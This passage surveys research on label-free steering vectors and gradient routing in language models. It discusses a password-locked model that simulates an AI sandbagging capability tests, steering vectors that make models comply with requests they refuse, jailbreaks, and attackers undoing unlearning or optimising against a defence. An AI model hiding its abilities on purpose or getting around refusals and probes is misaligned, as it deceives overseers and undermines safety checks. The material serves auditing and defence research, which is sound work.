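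Mack settled for an algorithm by Sharan and Valiant that needs less compute. It is guaranteed to recover the directions only when there are far fewer of them than dimensions, which he thought reasonable for the handful of features that matter on a few prompts. In his early experiments, a simpler relative of this algorithm had often collapsed onto a few uninteresting directions. Sharan and Valiant avoid this by making the current estimates of the input directions orthogonal at the start of every round. Each round then computes the second-order response to each v, takes that response as the new u, and uses it to compute a new v. Mack shortened the algorithm to exploit a symmetry of the Hessian, and nobody has proved a guarantee for the shortened form.

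The two-dimensional example also shows why incoherence matters. At the normalised sum, (0.89, 0.45), both circuits respond equally, so Mack's update returns an equal mixture of v₁ and v₂, which is the same point. The algorithm can stay stuck there even though the Hessian contains the correct directions. For two equally strong circuits, the halfway point attracts nearby estimates when the cosine similarity of the input directions is above 0.5, as it is here (0.6), and repels them when it is below 0.5. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity far below 0.5, but two closely related features might be near it.

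### The exponential version

Mack recommends σ(x) = exp(x) − 1. Every derivative of this function equals 1 at zero, so the loss compares the DCT's derivatives of all orders with the network's.

This sounds much harder, but the algebra becomes simpler. Expanding the squares in the loss produces one part that doesn't depend on the DCT, one that compares the DCT with the network, and one that compares the DCT's terms with each other. The part that involves the network is a Taylor series, and it adds up to Δ itself. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising

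Σ α u·Δ(Rv) − ½ ΣΣ α α′ (u·u′)(exp(v·v′) − 1)

The single sum runs over the terms of the DCT, and the double sum runs over pairs of terms. Mack calls the single sum causal importance, and it is large when adding v at strength R moves the target layer far along u. (His printed theorem omits α from this sum, but his derivation includes it.) The double sum penalizes terms that resemble each other. The formula no longer contains the infinite series of tables, so an experimenter only has to run the model with Rv added and see what changes.

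One reader of the post suspected that a method based on derivatives would describe only local behaviour. That fairly describes the linear version. The exponential version measures the response at full strength, although its connection with the loss is exact only if R is small enough for the Taylor series to converge, and approximate otherwise. The fit also averages over a few prompts, so experimenters have to test separately whether a vector works on very different ones.

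To maximise the causal importance, Mack devised an algorithm called orthogonalised gradient iteration (OGI). It works on all m terms in parallel:

1. Start with the input and output directions from the projected linear version.
2. Make the input directions orthogonal to one another.
3. Run the model with each Rv added. The average change at the target layer becomes the new u for that v.
4. Backpropagate from u·Δ(Rv), using the previous u, to find the direction in which v should move. That direction becomes the new v.
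5. Rescale every u and v to length 1, and return to step 2. About ten rounds are usually enough.
6. Solve a set of linear equations for the strengths α.

Ordinary gradient ascent would move v slightly in the direction of the gradient, but step 4 of OGI replaces v with the gradient. This makes sense because v must have length 1. At a peak under this constraint, no sideways movement can improve the score, so the gradient points along v, and replacing v with the rescaled gradient leaves it unchanged. This doesn't prove that OGI will reach a peak, but related algorithms that take large steps tend to do better than ordinary gradient ascent.

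Step 2 takes the place of the similarity penalty, which OGI otherwise ignores. Each round ends with new v's that don't have to be orthogonal, so the final directions can overlap. Mack orthogonalizes only the input directions. When he also orthogonalized the output directions, training became less stable and the results less interesting, and he suspected that many input directions lead to a smaller number of outputs.

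No theorem guarantees that OGI finds the true circuits. Mack considered it plausible under incoherence and had a preliminary demonstration on synthetic data.

### The April method as a special case

The theory also offers an explanation of why the earlier search worked. Take a DCT with one term. For any given v, the best output direction u is the one along which the target layer actually moves, and then u·Δ(Rv) is just ‖Δ(Rv)‖, the size of the change. The objective becomes

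α ‖Δ(Rv)‖ − ½ α² (e − 1)

Choosing the best α leaves ‖Δ(Rv)‖² divided by the constant 2(e − 1), so the best v is the one that changes the target layer most. The April method, with its default setting of p = 2, searched for the same v.

The remaining difference is that the April method adds up the sizes of the separate changes, whereas a DCT averages the changes first and then measures the size of the average. If a vector pushes the target layer one way on one prompt and the opposite way on another, the pushes cancel in a DCT, but both count in the April method. Mack expected the April method to give more variety and the DCT to generalise slightly better, but he hadn't compared them systematically.

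His earlier procedure, which finds vectors one at a time, also resembles an established method for decomposing tables of derivatives. Such decompositions can recover individual circuits where the SVD returns mixtures, which gives some reason to expect each vector to have a single meaning. This argument depends on the hypothesis that the network's response is a sum of shallow circuits.

### Choosing R

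The theory also gives some guidance on R. If R is very small, the Jacobian dominates the loss and the ambiguity of the linear version returns. If R is very large, the highest derivatives dominate, and these are probably noisy. Mack therefore wanted a value at which the response was clearly nonlinear, but not too strongly so.

To find it, he draws random directions v of length 1 and uses the Jacobian J to predict the response to each as R·Jv, as if the network were linear. He adds up the squared errors of these predictions,

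E(R) = Σ ‖Δ(Rv) − R·Jv‖²

and searches for the R at which E(R) equals a fixed number λ. Suppose there is only one random direction, and the target layer moves by R + 0.1R² along a single line. The linear prediction is R, so the squared error is 0.01R⁴, and this reaches 0.5 when R is about 2.7.

He uses the same R to train the DCT and to steer with it, because he thinks a network probably does its meaningful computation where its gates switch on or off, which is also where the response stops being linear.

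This replaces one number that somebody has to choose, R, with another, λ. That is an improvement if the same λ works everywhere, and Mack found that λ = 0.5 worked on several models of about 7 billion parameters with ten layers between source and target. It's not obvious why one value should work everywhere, because E(R), as he defines it, grows with the number of random directions and the typical size of a model's activations, and both can vary between experiments. On one specially trained version of Mistral-7B, the procedure gave R = 0.21, which was too small to do anything meaningful, so he multiplied it by four for steering. He called the procedure preliminary and expected later work to refine or replace it.

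### Speed, and how the versions compare

On a 7-billion-parameter model with one training prompt, OGI can learn 512 steering vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Ten rounds with 512 vectors take 5,120 backward passes through the slice of the network, not many more than the 4,096 needed for a full Jacobian. The April method needed up to 1,000 steps to converge. In a later comment, Mack wrote that the bottleneck had become generating text, which an auditor needs in order to judge the vectors.

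Mack compared the versions on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat by measuring how far the best vector shifted the model from declining a request towards accepting it. Each version learned 512 vectors between layers 10 and 20, using 2 to 16 training prompts. He used 32 prompts to choose the best vector and another 100 to test it, and repeated the experiment with ten random orderings of the data.

The exponential version scored highest with every number of training prompts, followed by the quadratic and then the projected linear version. All three scored around 8, while the full linear version scored about −6. More training prompts made little difference, and Mack suggests using 8 or 12.

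He attributes the ranking to overlapping features, which the full linear version can't represent. This explains only part of it, because the projected linear version also has orthogonal input directions, yet it did nearly as well as the exponential version. And since OGI starts from the projected directions, some of its large advantage over the full Jacobian may come from its starting point. The experiment shows that the exact Jacobian was a poor choice here, but it is much weaker evidence that the higher derivatives matter. This matters because some later methods, such as Ayyub and Strand's, use only the Jacobian.

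Mack recommends that someone looking for one prominent behaviour try the projected linear version first. He argues for the exponential version mainly because it seemed to him to find more kinds of behaviour, including contexts like the April Minecraft vector, though he hadn't measured this.

He gives one such example from Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, which has 64 layers, twice as many as the 7B model. Training between layers 10 and 20 still produced interesting vectors, so the slice may not need to get deeper as models do. One vector made the model interpret everything as music theory. When asked about identity theft, it explained that this is when a musician takes the melody of one song and plays it over the chords of another. Mack thought larger models were better at inventing a reason to bring up the subject a vector had activated. He had spent only a couple of hours on this model and described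 the example as cherry-picked.

The evidence for the output directions is weaker. Mack tested them by ablation, removing them from the model to see whether its behaviour changed. Individual directions had a weaker effect than he had hoped, though averages of many directions did better. He concluded that a DCT's output direction may capture a side effect of the model's decision rather than the decision itself. If so, the steering vectors can still be useful, but it is somewhat less plausible that circuits read one meaningful direction and write another.

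### A password-locked mathematics model

The most informative test used a model with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained DeepSeek-Math-7B to do mathematics properly only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. Its accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, was 65% with the password and 3% without it. Such models simulate an AI that deliberately does badly on capability tests.

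Mack trained an exponential DCT on eight MATH questions without the password, using the same settings as before. He tried the vectors on 32 further questions and chose the one that gave the most correct answers. On 100 new questions, that vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%.

He describes this as recovering 32% of the locked performance. The figure refers to the gap between the locked and unlocked model:

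(23 − 3) / (65 − 3) = 20/62 ≈ 32%

Steering therefore closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the locked and unlocked models. With 100 test questions, the true accuracy with this vector could plausibly be from about 15% to 32%, still far above the locked model's 3%.

As with the step-by-step arithmetic in April, the model must already have had the ability. An auditor who saw the jump in accuracy would know that the model had been performing below its ability, but would have a poor idea of how far below, because the best vector raised accuracy to only about a third of its real level.

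The experiment was also less unsupervised than the training method. The DCT never used the correct answers, but Mack needed them to pick one vector out of 512. He tested that vector on new questions, so the 23% is a fair estimate for it, but not for a typical vector. This procedure is reasonable when an auditor suspects that a model is hiding its mathematical ability and has an answer key. It would be much harder to use for a behaviour that nobody has thought of, because there would be no answer key for scoring the vectors. Mack later wrote that, with at least ten prompts, the method is good at finding many vectors for the most prominent concept in the data. If so, choosing the prompts already guides much of the search.

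### A test by other researchers

All these results come from a forum post by the method's inventor, and most of them are from models with about 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside comparison, using DCTs and contrastive extraction as baselines for its own method, K-Steering. K-Steering trains a classifier to recognise attributes in a model's activations, then changes the activations in whatever direction the classifier responds to.

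The task was to make models of 3 to 7 billion parameters adopt one of six conversational tones or one of ten debate styles. The researchers trained 256 DCT vectors without labels. For each tone or style, they chose the vector that most increased a classifier's confidence that the attribute was present.

With one attribute at a time, the DCT vectors did better than contrastive vectors in three of five comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The largest difference was for debate styles on Llama-3.2-3B, where the DCT vectors raised the classifier's probability by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.02 for the contrastive vectors. K-Steering beat the DCT vectors in all five comparisons. When the researchers combined two or three attributes by averaging vectors, DCT and contrastive vectors each won some comparisons, and K-Steering beat or tied the DCT vectors in all of them.

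Vectors trained without labels could compete with vectors computed from 100 labelled pairs, which is fairly impressive, but the comparison isn't quite even. Oozeer and colleagues selected the DCT vectors by their effect on a classifier and also used a classifier to score the results, which may have inflated the DCT vectors' scores. On the other hand, they trained the DCTs over the last five layers of each model, whereas Mack usually used ten layers starting much earlier, so they may not have seen the method at its best.

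## Replications, rival searches and what the vectors represent

A result from the summer of 2024 makes it hard to believe that, when one of Mack's vectors makes a model write code, the vector's direction is simply the model's own "write code" switch.

### More than 800 directions for writing code

Goldman-Wetzler, another MATS participant whom Turner mentored, reported the result in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*. He started from a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in Python. When given a request it would normally refuse, the steered model wrote a Python class definition.

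He then looked for other vectors with the same effect. The original vector acts at layer 8, and he recorded the activations it produced at layer 16, averaged over token positions. He used gradient descent to adjust a new vector at layer 8 until it produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. After every step, he kept the new vector orthogonal to the original and to those he had already found by removing any component along them.

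The search produced 1,558 of the 2,048 vectors that the model's residual stream has room for before the rest shrank towards zero. Most of the vectors up to the high 800s made the model write code, usually Python and occasionally what looked like JavaScript. After about the 1,032nd, most produced either refusals or ordinary prose that complied with the request.

To check the vectors without relying on reading the outputs, he measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector and those under the original. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence stayed near zero up to about the 700th vector, then began to jump between low and high values. This check covers only the start of the answer to one prompt, though he reports that the vectors also produced code on other kinds of prompt.

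If each behaviour had one direction, nothing orthogonal to the coding vector should have made the model write code. The one-direction view could still be right if all 800 vectors have a small component along a single true coding direction. The squares of a unit vector's components along orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so the typical component here could be no larger than √(1/800), or about 0.035. Such vectors would have to be about 28 times as long as the true one to have an equally large component along it. The new vectors were in fact much longer than the original, which had length 7, and when Goldman-Wetzler shortened some of them to 7, the model went back to refusing.

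But averaging the vectors made them work less well. If this were the explanation, averaging should have helped, because the shared component would have survived while the rest partly cancelled. With the average of the first two vectors, the model sometimes wrote code, sometimes refused and sometimes mixed the two. The average of the first three made it comply in prose, and the average of the first 20 had no visible effect on its refusal. The later layers seem to respond to each vector separately.

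Goldman-Wetzler had two hypotheses and thought neither was fully right. One is that the model stores common features redundantly. A network that packs many features into overlapping directions might keep several directions for "code" and use whichever interferes least with the other features it is representing. More common features should have more of these directions. He repeated the search with three other MELBO vectors and found far fewer close matches for "respond as an alien species" and "set a science problem" than for code or weakened refusals. But he noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and he doubted that a model would need 800 directions for one concept.

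The other hypothesis is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning that they exploit the later layers without resembling anything the model normally computes. Their length suggests this, although he had not penalised length, so shorter ones may exist. But the vectors also worked on other prompts, and he saw no reason why adversarial vectors should be plentiful for code and scarce for aliens. He suggested testing the hypothesis by having the model write code many times without steering and checking whether any of the vectors were strongly present in its residual stream.

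A weaker version of "one behaviour, one direction" is still possible. The search made every new vector reproduce the same activations at layer 16, so the model could have a single direction for code there, which many different vectors at layer 8 can activate. Mack had suspected something similar when he fitted DCTs. A label-free vector would then be one of many ways to produce the same layer-16 state, and that state would be a better candidate than the vector for a real unit of the model. The state could also be a region rather than a direction, since the search targeted only one point.

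Refusal shows the same pattern in larger models. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 directions with an objective adapted from the DCT. For a given request that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused, an average of 267 of them made it comply, although the mean cosine similarity between the directions was only 0.06. This may be useful to developers, since *Deep Causal Transcoding* suggests that using many variants of a "truth serum" vector would make it harder for a model to learn a way around them during training.

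*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder effect for formality, politeness and sentiment. The experimenters added a random unit vector at right angles to each steering vector and compared the results on 100 new prompts. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for a Llama model and 0.13 for a Qwen model, and they counted anything under 0.2 as negligible. So the behaviour doesn't determine an exact direction. This is weaker evidence than 800 vectors at right angles to one another, though, because the altered vector still contains all of the original and random directions mostly have little effect on models anyway.

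### A four-day replication

Two participants in ARENA, a technical training programme, spent four days testing whether they could get MELBO to work on another model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They described the results in *ARENA4.0 Capstone*. They called themselves newcomers to the field and warned readers to expect errors.

They trained 128 vectors on one prompt that the model refuses. One vector weakened refusals, and subtracting it made the model decline to tell a joke or write a haiku about flowers. Even with the vector added, the model often just listed implausible meanings for the question. Other vectors made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Two made it act something like a crisis helpline, so it answered a question about the capital of the UK by talking about mental health support. They didn't find a Minecraft vector and didn't attempt the backdoor experiment.

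The method worked well with the source layer a quarter of the way through the model and the target layer three quarters of the way through. Choosing the strength R took longer. The researchers tried many values and scored the steered texts for variety and, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, for comprehensibility. Variety peaked at an R of 0.7 to 0.75, close to the value they had already picked by eye. (They describe the variety score as the mean cosine similarity between texts, but that should be highest when R is tiny and the texts are all the same, so they presumably plotted something closer to its opposite.) Comprehensibility began to fall at about 0.55, and by 0.9 most of the output was nonsense. An auditor using the most varied setting therefore has to filter out some gibberish.

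### Power steering

Ayyub and Strand asked how much of MELBO is left if one keeps only its linear approximation. The direction with the largest linear effect is the first right singular vector of the Jacobian J, which they find by starting with a random v and repeatedly replacing it with

JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

Each round multiplies v's component along every singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value. If the largest singular value is 2 and the next is 1, the first component grows fourfold relative to the second each round, or about a thousandfold after five rounds. Backpropagation gives the products without computing J itself. To find several vectors, they run the procedure on them together and orthogonalize them after each round. *An exploration of the J lens* applies the same decomposition to the map from a layer to the model's final output.

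The method takes about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. According to *Power Steering*, the forum post that introduced it, computing 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour for one prompt on eight A100 chips. The post also gives a simple rule for strength, which is to make a vector's length 0.35 times that of the residual stream. This largely fixed two problems with using a fixed length. Early-layer vectors had produced gibberish and late-layer vectors had done very little, because activations are much larger in late layers.

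The main comparison used Qwen3-14B and questions about corrigibility, which here means accepting correction or shutdown by humans. MELBO and power steering each produced 12 vectors from a single prompt, while contrastive extraction produced one vector from 150 prompts. The best MELBO and power steering vectors performed about equally well, and both changed the model's answers more than the contrastive vector did. But at high strengths they made the model fail to give a clear answer more often, which the contrastive vector never did. The comparison probably favours MELBO and power steering somewhat, since Ayyub seems to have picked the best of each method's 12 vectors using the same questions he tested them on.

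Ayyub and Strand later extended the comparison to seven evaluations in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. MELBO and power steering again beat contrastive extraction, including when they applied a vector from one evaluation to another. Power steering closely matched MELBO when they measured the probabilities of the answers but was modestly worse when a language model judged the generated text.

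This is hard to reconcile with Mack's results, since the same linear approximation had worked poorly for him in April and December 2024. One difference is that a DCT averages the changes over token positions, whereas the power steering code keeps the positions separate, so opposite changes don't cancel. This difference can't explain the April result, which may have been due to the small model or the number of directions Mack examined.

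His theoretical objection to the Jacobian still stands, because it concerned which directions are the model's own. The SVD is ambiguous when singular values are nearly equal, and Ayyub found that after about the first five, the values were close together and the individual vectors were noisy. Yet he chose vector 9 for the corrigibility test. The Jacobian seems to contain useful steering directions without showing which correspond to separate mechanisms. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why so few vectors are enough. In Gemma-2-2B, a few directions dominate each layer's Jacobian, with similar profiles across inputs.

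Power steering worked best on what Ayyub calls decision forks, prompts where two responses compete, such as complying and refusing. On stories and coding tasks it mostly changed style and formatting. In an odd exception, one low-ranked vector sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse when Ayyub asked it to write a letter as a Victorian lighthouse keeper, although nothing in the request called for a refusal. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports a similar limit for another unsupervised method, in which one form of steering depends on the behaviours available under the prompt.

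He also ran a test close to the one Goldman-Wetzler had suggested. One of his vectors had made a base model do arithmetic step by step. He measured how strongly the model's unsteered activations pointed along this vector, compared with random directions. The ratio was 3.7 on arithmetic prompts and 0.6 on word problems without mathematics. An unhelpful vector from the same pair of layers scored 0.3 on arithmetic. This is fairly good evidence that the helpful vector corresponds to something the model computes without steering. A second helpful vector scored 2.2 on arithmetic but 5.4 on the problems without mathematics, so it may represent something more general, such as answering a question.

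The first vector also changed accuracy on other tasks, raising it from 0% to 71% on two-digit addition and from 11% to 84% on chained operations, but lowering it from 79% to 68% on hard word problems. The model could already multiply correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so Ayyub thought the vector might only be helping it parse the format of the questions. He had tuned the vector's strength for that format, which may account for some of the drop on word problems.

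### Sampling instead of pushing

One way to avoid unnatural directions is to use only activations the model produces by itself. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, have a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness. They average the activations near the end of the network over each answer, then use principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the answers vary most. They add and subtract each direction, and a second language model names the difference between the two resulting texts in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

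To check the results, they asked eight people which style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the discovered directions matched a requested control, compared with 38% when they analysed the text of the answers instead of the activations. The matching was lenient enough to count "snarkiness" as "sarcasm". On DeepSeek-7B-Chat only 35% matched, because the largest differences between its answers were in structure and formatting.

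These directions are natural by construction, but the method can't find a behaviour that never appears in the 30 answers. It would therefore be a poor way to look for a backdoor. In preliminary tests, contrastive vectors also steered more strongly. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest sampling to decide which styles are worth steering, then using contrastive extraction to steer them.

They contrast their approach with a 2026 paper by Mack, Nina Panickssery and Turner, which has the same title as Mack and Turner's 2024 post. They describe its method as optimising unsupervised perturbations to a model's internals and learning interpretable low-rank adapters that bring out latent modes of behaviour.

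In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues ask when an unsupervised method is guaranteed to find the right concepts. Without further assumptions, no such guarantee is possible, because infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. They sort a model's responses into classes of behaviour and assume that, for every underlying concept, some pair of classes differs only in that concept. They also assume a log-linear relationship between concepts and behaviour. They prove that, under these assumptions, their method recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

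In a synthetic test with two linearly mixed concepts, the recovered concepts correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary autoencoder. The study also examined refusals in language models, but the true concepts there are unknown, so nobody can verify the assumption. The method also needs classes of behaviour as a starting point, so it can explain a behaviour someone has noticed more easily than find a new one.

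### What to expect from a fixed vector

Even a vector that matches something real in the model may steer it unreliably. Steering vectors often work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied contrastive vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out why this happens more with some behaviours than others.

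How reliably a steering vector works depends partly on how well its training examples agree. Suppose three quarters of the activation differences averaged to make a vector are +1 along some direction and the rest are −1. The average is +0.5, which pushes a quarter of the cases the wrong way. Across the 36 behaviours, those with closer agreement had larger effects and fewer prompts that moved in the wrong direction.

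Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun measured this as

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. If the averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 1, d′ is 2. When Braun changed the kind of prompt used for training, the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which is another case of several directions for one behaviour.

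Braun concluded that a single direction is often too simple to approximate how a model represents a behaviour. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and replaces the fixed vector with a direction that depends on the current activations.

Braun didn't test label-free vectors, but they are applied in the same way and seem to have the same weakness. In Ayyub's corrigibility test, every method shifted the median answer but left a substantial share of answers on the wrong side. A developer can therefore expect a fixed vector to change how often a behaviour occurs, but can't rely on it for any particular prompt. This matters less in an audit, where bringing out a hidden behaviour once may be enough to start an investigation.

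### Training a defence

Label-free vectors can also be useful when they don't correspond to anything natural. Chen and colleagues use them to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Because defences trained on known jailbreaks tend to fail on new kinds, the researchers use an unsupervised search to simulate the activations of a jailbroken model. They train a small network to push those activations back towards refusal while leaving ordinary ones alone, alternating between finding activations the defence handles badly and improving the defence.

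They tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against six families of attack. The average score for harmful compliance fell from 60% to 5% on Mistral, from 33% to 4% on Qwen and from 15% to 4% on Llama. An attacker who optimised against the defence raised the score for one attack on Mistral from 7% to 16%, compared with 63% without any defence.

The defence also increased refusals of harmless questions that merely sound risky. On Llama, the refusal rate for these questions rose from 7% to 17%, compared with 49% for a rival defence with a slightly better safety score. The simulated activations don't have to match a concept in the model for the defence to work, but they must resemble those that real attacks cause. The defence improved as this overlap grew during training.

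Defending a model against a known type of failure is still easier than discovering an unknown one. Researchers had planted the backdoors and the locked mathematical ability that Mack's searches brought out. The unplanned finds, such as the crisis helpline and the lighthouse keeper's refusal, look like familiar products of safety training appearing in the wrong context. The models were also fairly small by current standards. Mack's largest had 32 billion parameters and Ayyub and Strand's had 14 billion, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well the searches would work in an audit of a frontier model.

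## Gradient routing

The searches described so far look for directions that matter inside a trained model. As the 800 coding vectors showed, a direction that works may not be one the model normally uses. With gradient routing, researchers avoid the search by choosing before training which part of the network will learn what. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, October 2024), which Turner co-authored, proposed the method and tested it on image models, language models and a small reinforcement learner.

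Gradient routing tries to make assumption 3, separability, true for capabilities a developer picks in advance. If it succeeds, the developer knows where each one is and can delete it. Cloud and colleagues call this mechanistic supervision, which means using labels to shape a network's internals without changing the training loss.

### Masking the gradient

Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, which measures how wrong the network's prediction is. It computes how much the loss would change if each intermediate value in the network changed slightly, and these derivatives determine how the weights change. Gradient routing multiplies some of the derivatives by chosen numbers during backpropagation, and the numbers can differ between training examples.

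Let L be the loss on training example i, let v be some intermediate value, and let u stand for each of the values that the network computes directly from v. The routed derivative D is

Dᵢ(v) = Σᵤ αᵢ(v,u) · Dᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v, with Dᵢ(L) = 1

If every α is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. Setting α to 0 on a connection blocks example i's gradient from flowing back through it. Suppose v feeds into two later values that both rise one-for-one with v, and the loss has derivatives of 3 and 2 with respect to them. The ordinary derivative for v is 3 + 2 = 5. Blocking the gradient through the first connection leaves 2.

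In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, this takes one line per masked layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but stops derivatives from flowing back through them. An activation of 3 stays 3 whether the mask is 1 or 0, so later layers receive the same input. But the weights that produced the activation learn from the example only when the mask is 1. The extra computation is negligible.

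Gradient routing doesn't change the forward pass, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. Penalising behaviour that a developer has labelled as bad, by contrast, changes what training rewards, and a model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only in cases the labels don't cover. In gradient routing, the labels only determine which parts of the model learn from each example, so evading them doesn't lower the loss. Some of the experiments also add a penalty on large activations, but it applies to every example regardless of its label.

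The mask can also be a negative number, in which case the weights behind it learn to do worse on the example. And a mask on an activation controls only the weights that compute it, along with earlier weights whose influence passes through it. Later layers still learn from the example as usual. (Selective gradient masking, a 2025 variant, masks the updates to parameters instead.)

### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

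The simplest test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Cloud and colleagues trained one on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with a code of 32 numbers. They let images of 0 to 4 update the encoder only through the top half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom half.

To find out what each half of the code contained, the researchers trained extra decoders, called certificates, to reconstruct all ten digits from one half. Training a certificate did not change the encoder, so the certificate could use only the information already in that half. Over 20 runs, the certificate for the bottom half had an average error per pixel of 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4. Its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant, so the bottom half lacked most of the information about those digits.

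Routing needed a strong L1 penalty in the training loss to do this. The penalty grows with the total size of the numbers in the code, which discourages the encoder from storing more than it needs. With the penalty but no routing, the error was 0.13 for both groups of digits. The two groups' errors were also about equal when routing was used without the penalty.

Cloud and colleagues think that separating digits is unnatural for a network, presumably because digits share strokes. When they trained an autoencoder only on 5 to 9, without a penalty, a certificate could reconstruct 0 to 4, which the encoder had never seen, from its code just as well as 5 to 9. Adding an L1 penalty gave a fairly specialised code, with errors of 0.27 on 0 to 4 and 0.11 on 5 to 9. So routing is not the only way to get a specialised half, but it lets one network learn all ten digits at the same time.

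The team also split a larger image classifier, assigning 50 of the 100 categories in the CIFAR100 dataset to each half of its final channels. The split worked but reduced accuracy significantly. Brief follow-up checks suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused the loss.

### One dimension for California

The team tried to put a single concept in a chosen place in a language model. They trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every dimension of the residual stream except the first. In those layers, the model could learn to predict the word only through weights that write to that dimension. They left the gradients for all other tokens unchanged.

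A language model has an output vector for each token, and the token becomes more likely when the final residual stream points along that vector. The team ranked all the tokens by how closely their output vectors lined up with the chosen dimension. "California" came first, followed by two fragments and variants of the word, then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. The top 300 also included Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, as well as tokens with no obvious connection, such as "timeout" and "villain". The team had routed only "California", so the model had learned on its own to align related names with the same dimension.

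The dimension could also be used to steer the model. The team printed five samples of the model's text without steering, and none mentions California. They then subtracted 30 from the dimension after layer 10 (the California direction happened to be negative) and printed five more. Four of these mention California, though one of the four describes the California wine industry as the third largest in Florida.

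Unlike a contrastive steering vector, this control changes only one number in the residual stream, and the experimenters chose which one before training. The experiment doesn't show that the model represents California only in that dimension, because they didn't report whether the model could still write about the state after they deleted the dimension. They suspected that giving many concepts their own dimensions in this simple way would make the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

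### Expand, Route, Ablate

The main application is unlearning, or removing a capability from a model. Most unlearning methods modify a trained model, and an attacker can often restore the capability by retraining it on a few examples. This suggests that the methods suppress the capability without removing what produces it. Cloud and colleagues wanted to concentrate a capability in known neurons during training and then delete those neurons.

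They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model that learns from short children's stories. The forget set, the data whose influence they wanted to remove, was every story containing a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland". These made up 20% of the 400,000 training stories. All the other stories formed the retain set, on which the model should stay good. The method has three steps:

1. Expand: add 64 new neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
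2. Route: train the model from scratch, steering what it learns from forest stories towards the new neurons.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

The routing works token by token. In a forest story, "tree" gets the strongest mask, which multiplies the gradients in the original neurons by −0.75, so those neurons learn to predict the word worse. "The" is equally common in both kinds of story and gets no mask. Words in between get intermediate multipliers. For example, "bird" is about four times as common in forest stories and gets a multiplier of roughly 0.27.

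The team compared the method with three alternatives:

- Data filtering trains a new model without the forest stories. With perfect labels this is the gold standard, because the forget set then has no influence on the model.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations on forest stories turn into noise, while those on other stories stay as they were.
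- DEMix gives each layer two separate MLPs, one that runs only on forest stories and another that runs only on the rest. Deleting the forest MLPs is then the unlearning step.

When every forest story had a label, RMU raised the loss on forest stories most, but retraining on 64 of them undid most of the effect. Data filtering withstood retraining best. After retraining, the Expand, Route, Ablate model had a higher forest loss than the RMU model, but it was also worse in general, and the two methods were equal after a correction for this. Applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate was more robust than either alone.

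Nobody can label every harmful document in a real training set, so the team also tested partial labelling. They labelled only a random fraction of the forest stories and treated the others as retain data. This hurts data filtering badly. If half of the 80,000 forest stories are labelled, filtering leaves the other 40,000 in the training data, and the model learns about forests from them. Expand, Route, Ablate beat all the alternatives at every level of partial labelling, both before and after retraining.

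A comparison with a control model suggests that routing caused this. When the team repeated the same steps without routing, adding the extra neurons, deleting them and fine-tuning, the deletion had almost no effect.

The negative masks train the original neurons to make words like "tree" less likely, and the new neurons have to compensate, which Cloud and colleagues call an "internal tug of war". Deleting the new neurons would then raise the forest loss even if the original neurons had lost no information about forests. In preliminary measurements, the team compared the final model with one trained without forest stories. The final model had higher loss on the unrouted tokens in forest stories and lower loss on the routed ones, the opposite of what simple suppression would produce. But some of the extra loss on unrouted tokens may reflect general damage to the model.

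### Absorption

Routing some of the forest stories also affects what the model learns from the others. This is surprising because the unlabelled stories could update any neuron, including those that survived the deletion. Cloud and colleagues explain this by an effect they call absorption. Routing the labelled stories builds useful features in the new neurons. These features are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so its predictions are already fairly good. That leaves little error to learn from, so training does little to build the same features elsewhere.

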